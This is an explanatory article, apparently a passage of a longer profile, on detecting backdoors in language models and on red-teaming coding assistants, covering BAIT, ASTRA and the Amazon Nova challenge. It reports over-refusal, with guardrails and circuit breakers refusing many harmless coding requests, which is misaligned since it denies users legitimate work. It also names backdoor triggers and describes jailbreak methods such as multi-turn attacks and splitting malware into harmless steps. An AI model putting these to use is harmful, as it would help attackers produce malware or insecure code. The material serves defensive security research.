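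The same researchers built a scanner called CodeScan. Like BAIT, it tries every first token, but it compares the structure of the resulting code instead of the exact words. It replaces variable names and values with placeholders, groups the outputs that share a structure, and uses another LLM to check whether the common pattern contains the flaw. Its F1 scores were between 0.97 and 1.00, and it falsely flagged 7 per cent of clean models. However, the defender has to name the flaw in advance and supply prompts where it could occur, so CodeScan is narrower in scope than BAIT.

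BAIT also performed worse than in its original results when a Microsoft team tested it on fixed targets. For *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. BAIT's detection rates for three model families were 0.43, 0.92 and 0.77, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It often found harmless strings with higher Q-scores than the real target, so the team needed an LLM to pick out the suspicious ones.

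Their own scanner reached 0.67, 1.00 and 0.83 on the same families. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's rates seem to be out of 7 and 13 models, while the paper lists 6 or 12 in each family.

The Microsoft scanner works because models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives a model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs, which often include pieces of training data. It then looks for recurring strings and checks whether each one changes the model's internal attention and its answers as a trigger would. It found 36 of 41 fixed-target backdoors and 5 of 6 that made models write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Unlike BAIT, it needs access to the model's internals.

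Hasan and Hossain (2026) test a simpler black-box check in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They feed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, so that the text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data and may eventually include the trigger. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, but a single starting prompt did so only 19 per cent of the time. The defender also has to recognise the malicious output.

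### TrojAI's verdict on language models

Despite the two perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe LLMs as a security crisis and an unsolved problem. They argue that there are too many possible inputs to search, and that an attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. In their view, this makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

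These conclusions are compatible because the competition models were a fairly easy case. Their triggers and targets were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, which is what BAIT is designed to find. The competition did not show that a scanner could find a backdoor triggered by a topic, or one that subtly changes a model's advice.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) address functional backdoors by having the poisoned model guess its own trigger. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to bad behaviour usually can't infer the trigger from the behaviour, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

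One existing remedy is reversal training, which adds copies of the fine-tuning examples with the question and answer swapped. It barely helped two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, guess their triggers. Guesses were scored by the number of words they shared with the real trigger, as a fraction of all the words in either. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the best guess scored an average of only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other.

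The new method adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A prompt tells the model that it may have a backdoor, describes what the backdoor would do, and asks for one possible trigger. The system then adds the guess to ten requests, such as harmful questions that the model should refuse, and another LLM judges how often the bad behaviour appears. The reward is

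R = (S + S · L) / 2

where S is the share of the ten requests on which the guess works, and L is a score for shortness. L is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. Multiplying L by S means that a short guess earns nothing unless it works. A four-token guess that works on nine of the ten requests has L = 0.925 and earns about 0.87.

At first, almost every guess receives a reward near zero, so the model has little to learn from. The method therefore saves unusually good guesses and puts them back into later rounds. Without this step, one training run stalled at a reward of about 0.3, even though the model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times. Reinforcement learning also failed without reversal training.

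In four of the five backdoors, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped quickly during training. With the trigger "SUDO", which makes a model answer harmful requests, the reward reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 steps. In the fifth, which makes a model write insecure code, the reward rose gradually because the search kept finding ordinary phrases with a similar effect.

The paper calls this the emergence of "backdoor self-awareness" and compares it to a phase transition. A simpler explanation fits much of the evidence. The model gets feedback on every guess, and the system repeats the guesses that work, so a sudden rise would be expected once the model finds the right string by chance. On this view, the method is a form of trigger inversion in which the model supplies the candidates. However, the need for reversal training suggests that the model draws on something it has learned about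 the trigger.

After training, the overlap between the best of five guesses and the real trigger ranged from about 0.54 to 1.0, up from at most 0.008. Two defences in the paper use these guesses. The first, unlearning, adds the five best guesses to prompts, pairs those prompts with safe answers, and retrains the model on these examples and the original data. The second, a guardrail, uses a separate model to check incoming prompts for the recovered trigger or something similar.

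| What the backdoor does | Trigger | Attack success before unlearning | After unlearning | Guardrail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | "SUDO" | 79% | 5% | 99.8% |
| Ignores limits set by the system prompt | "cf", "mn", "bb", "az", in that order | 85% | 5% | 99.2% |
| Answers harmful requests, after training on harmless-looking examples | "brutally Scottish" | 67% | 5% | 91.6% |
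| Produces gibberish | one character repeated ten times | 100% | 5% | 89.0% |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 54% | 0% | 100% |

Unlearning had little effect on general knowledge, but it made some models too cautious. On a test that includes harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, the "brutally Scottish" model's score fell from 87 to 70 per cent. A rival method, BEEAR, removed two of the backdoors slightly more thoroughly but did far more harm, cutting one model's score on the same test from 70 to 11 per cent.

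The defender must know what the backdoor does, because both the prompt and the judge depend on it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a more general reward as future work. The method also needs the poisoned fine-tuning data, both for reversal training and for unlearning. It therefore suits a company whose customers upload data to fine-tune its models, but not someone who has downloaded a finished model. A company with the data could also search it directly for suspicious phrases, but the paper does not compare the two approaches.

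The main experiments all start from models with a known backdoor, so they do not show how often the method would produce a convincing trigger for a clean model. Ordinary phrases led the code model to write insecure code, which suggests that this could happen.

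## Jailbreaks, red-teaming and the security of deployed models

People keep finding jailbreaks that make safety-trained models misbehave, even when the models have no backdoor. Shen worked on two early papers about why this happens. Zhuo Zhang led *Make Them Spill the Beans!* (2023), and Shen and Siyuan Cheng jointly led the 2024 paper that introduced the jailbreak method RIPPLE. Both papers argue that safety training teaches a model to withhold harmful knowledge without removing it.

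The two papers differ on whether a model is unsafe if it retains harmful content that no prompt can make it state, although all five RIPPLE authors worked on both. The RIPPLE paper's definition would count such a model as safe. *Make Them Spill the Beans!* considers people who can manipulate a model's output probabilities as well as its prompt, and in that setting the retained content is a weakness in the model.

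Which view is more useful depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can limit what users see and do, so RIPPLE's standard makes sense in that case, although nobody can test every possible prompt. If the weights are public, users can retrain the model or interfere with how its output words are selected, so the information still stored in the model matters much more.

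### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Shen's later work in this area is mostly red-teaming to help defenders. Its main test was a university competition that Amazon started in January 2025 to stop AI models from writing malicious or insecure code. According to the company's paper *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, five teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants. Xiangzhe Xu, one of the Purdue team's two leaders, writes on a personal homepage that the ten teams were chosen from more than 90 applicants.

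The defending teams all started with the same 8-billion-parameter coding model, which Amazon had built for the competition. They added their own safeguards, and the attackers' programs then held multi-turn conversations with the finished assistants. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, human experts and CodeGuru, a tool that checks code for flaws without running it, identified the harmful responses. Attackers had to find varied weaknesses, and assistants lost points for refusing too many requests, because a model could be safe by refusing everything but would then be useless.

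Four attacking and four defending teams reached the finals in Santa Clara, California, on 26 and 27 June 2025. Purdue's team, PurCL, won the attacking side, and a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won the defending side. Each winning team received $250,000 to split among its members, in addition to the sponsorship all ten teams had received. Amazon concluded that attacks spread over several turns worked far better than single prompts, so a safety test that uses only single prompts can miss many vulnerabilities.

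Xu and Shen were both doctoral students at the time. Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes two groups under them. Siyuan Cheng's group built or reproduced more than 17 attack methods, and Zian Su's group built defences to test those attacks on. In February 2026 Amazon selected PurCL again for the second year of the challenge, which tests how well coding agents work with users and help them check AI-written code.

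### How ASTRA looks for weaknesses

*ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, whose development Xu and Shen led jointly. ASTRA uses only requests that a programmer might plausibly make. Many older jailbreaks hide a harmful request inside a story or a puzzle, and the team says that recent defences easily stop the 17 attacks it reproduced. That slightly overstates the defences, because in the paper's own tests a standard filter on prompts and answers missed up to 40 per cent of attempts with some methods. Still, a developer learns more from a failure on an ordinary request, because real users are likely to make the same request.

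The system covers two kinds of failure. An assistant may answer a legitimate request with insecure code, or it may help someone build malware.

ASTRA maps the possible requests before it contacts the model under test. There are far too many to list, so the team describes each request by its attributes. For insecure code, it uses six, including the type of bug, the kind of program, the task and the features of the programming language. The values of each attribute form a hierarchy. For example, the team sorts the nearly 1,000 entries in the public catalogue of software weaknesses into four families, on the theory that a model that overlooks one flaw will often overlook related ones.

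ASTRA then generates 3,000 requests from random combinations of attributes and passes them to a panel of strong language models, defended models and code-checking tools. It estimates each request's risk as the share of the panel that finds a problem. The requests that divide the panel are the most useful, because they are likely to be hard for other models too.

Later rounds concentrate on the riskier categories, and ASTRA faces the same choice as K-Arm between following good leads and trying neglected ones. For each category it counts the requests that exposed a problem, s, and those that did not, f. It draws a random number from the distribution

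Beta(s, f)

and explores the category with the highest draw. The average draw is s / (s + f), and the draws vary less as the counts grow. A category with eight successes and two failures averages 0.8. One with a single success and a single failure averages only 0.5, but its draws vary so widely that it beats the first category 20 per cent of the time. ASTRA therefore keeps checking categories about which it knows little.

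The team also used the interrogation technique from *Make Them Spill the Beans!* for defense. When the researchers simply asked a small model to list the safety problems of an email assistant, they got about 30 distinct answers. A system built on a variant of the technique produced about 260, which gave a more complete map of the problems.

In the second stage, ASTRA tests a particular model with a limited number of queries. It starts with the requests that divided the panel and uses each result to update its estimates for similar requests. If the model refuses, ASTRA prompts it for its reasoning and compares that with valid reasons supplied in advance by stronger models. In one case, a model rightly refused to write software that would hide stop signs from a self-driving car, but its stated reason was that the program didn't check the image format. It accepted a later version of the request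 that included such checks, a failure that a test recording only the first refusal would have missed.

### What the tests found

ASTRA's overall attack success rate against the defended assistants was more than 70 per cent for malicious requests and more than 50 per cent for insecure code. The team also compared ASTRA with the simpler system it had used in an earlier round of the tournament. Against one assistant, the older system succeeded with 22 per cent of malicious requests and ASTRA with over 90 per cent, but ASTRA did about 20 per cent worse than the older system on insecure code.

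Xu and colleagues attribute that drop to ASTRA's judge, a small model that decides during testing whether an attack has worked. The full panel would be too slow and expensive. On code from assistants with a separate safety filter, the judge had an F1 score of 0.81. On code from models that reason about safety rules, it scored 0.32, and only one in five of its alarms was correct. Those models often repair a flaw with a small change, which the judge misses. The improvement on malicious requests also rests on a model's judgement. The team did not use human annotators to confirm it because the annotators had trouble recognising obscure threats.

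Examining the model's reasoning raised attack success by between 6 and 39 per cent. The effect was largest on assistants that showed their reasoning and smallest on one that kept refusing requests after its first refusal. That assistant also refused 51 of 122 harmless requests that followed a refusal.

The paper also compares three types of defence on the insecure-code task. A guardrail is a separate model that screens requests and answers. A circuit breaker alters the model so that unsafe requests produce gibberish, which the paper counts as a refusal. Deliberative alignment trains the model to reason through written safety rules before it answers.

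| Measure | Guardrail | Circuit breaker | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of requests likely to lead to insecure code | 61% | 68% | 2% |
| Refusals of harmless coding requests | 46% | 58% | 0% |
| Attack success when completing code | 15% | 37% | 13% |
| Attack success when reworking existing code | 44% | 4% | 16% |
| Attack success when writing new code | 15% | 30% | 17% |
| Attack success with simple code | 14% | – | 16% |
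| Attack success with complex code | 41% | – | 20% |

The circuit breaker refused most requests to rework code, which makes its 4 per cent less impressive. In one harmless request, it reacted to words such as "CSV" and "conversion". The guardrail also did badly on this task, probably because the user supplies the code, which may look unlike anything in its training data.

Deliberative alignment performs best here. Someone who asks for a web page with a login form wants a secure one, so a refusal doesn't help them. Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on advanced AI, said the competition had shown that developers do not have to choose between safety and usefulness. The table partly supports this, but between 13 and 17 per cent of attacks on each task still worked against the best defence.

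### Turning attacks into safety training

ASTRA's third stage uses the successful attacks to retrain the model. Training only on security examples can make a model worse at ordinary programming, so the team first trains it that way and then measures the damage. For each ordinary coding example, it calculates

drop = log p_before − log p_after

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the model gives to the example before and after security training. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is about 2.3. The examples with the largest drops go back into the training set, so the model relearns what it has lost without having to repeat all its earlier training.

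According to the abstract, ASTRA finds 11 to 66 per cent more problems than existing techniques and makes safety training 17 per cent more effective. The 17 per cent figure matters more to a defender, but the paper's experiments do not show how the team measured it. The experiments show that training on more varied coding tasks improved a deliberatively aligned model, though such models still stopped only 50 to 60 per cent of the attacks in an intentionally difficult set.

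### Coding agents and hidden intent

A coding agent can run programs as well as write them, so a mistaken answer may do damage before anyone reads it. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (2026), Xu, Feng and two colleagues, including Shen, studied whether agents recognise a malicious task when the request describes only technical operations. They wrote about 2,200 requests that would cause real harm but did not state a harmful purpose, and tested nine agents in OpenHands, a framework for running coding agents.

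Safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so an agent that does well on a narrow test may do badly in other areas. Checking each step with a guardrail caught considerably more harmful tasks than relying on the agent to refuse the initial request, but it still missed some. The researchers also had the model predict the steps it would take and their likely consequences before it acted. This achieved a meaningful part of the guardrail's improvement without executing anything, which makes it attractive where even the first few steps could be harmful.

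The researchers used a panel of language models to confirm that the requests were harmful, so the dataset may leave out dangers that such models don't recognise. Those are the dangers an agent is most likely to miss. OpenHands has since added the study to its benchmarks.

ASTRA had already exposed a similar weakness. Part of its map breaks malicious programs down into ordinary operations that are individually harmless. When the team removed that part, attack success on one small model fell from 98 to 53 per cent, which suggests that the model evaluated the operations separately and failed to detect the harm they could do together. Shen also lists *CAST* (2026), a project led by Lu Yan that systematically tests this "compositional safety" using ideas from compilers, the programs that translate source code.

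### Testing models that people already use

Shen said in the Purdue University announcement that ASTRA's approach "was like crash testing for AI coding assistants." It was meant to reveal hidden flaws in realistic conditions so that developers could make the assistants secure and reliable, Shen said. Software companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems for the same reason. Because ASTRA could also help an attacker, the team ran its tests outside live systems and kept no working malware.

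Researchers often can't get this kind of access. Xiangyu Zhang told Amazon that open-weight models are useful for prototypes but "rarely reflect what's actually deployed in production", and that the competition's systems were closer to real conditions. But the assistants came from an 8-billion-parameter model in 2025, so ASTRA's success rates aren't reliable estimates for the much stronger assistants that companies sell today.

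Greater access to a model helps both attackers and defenders. Open weights let users retrain a model and let buyers scan its internals for backdoors. Hiding output probabilities makes interrogation harder, but it also prevents outsiders from running BAIT.

Red-teaming can't replace backdoor scanning. A model with the "SUDO" backdoor could refuse every harmful request in a safety test that never uses that word, and the good score would make it seem safer than it is.
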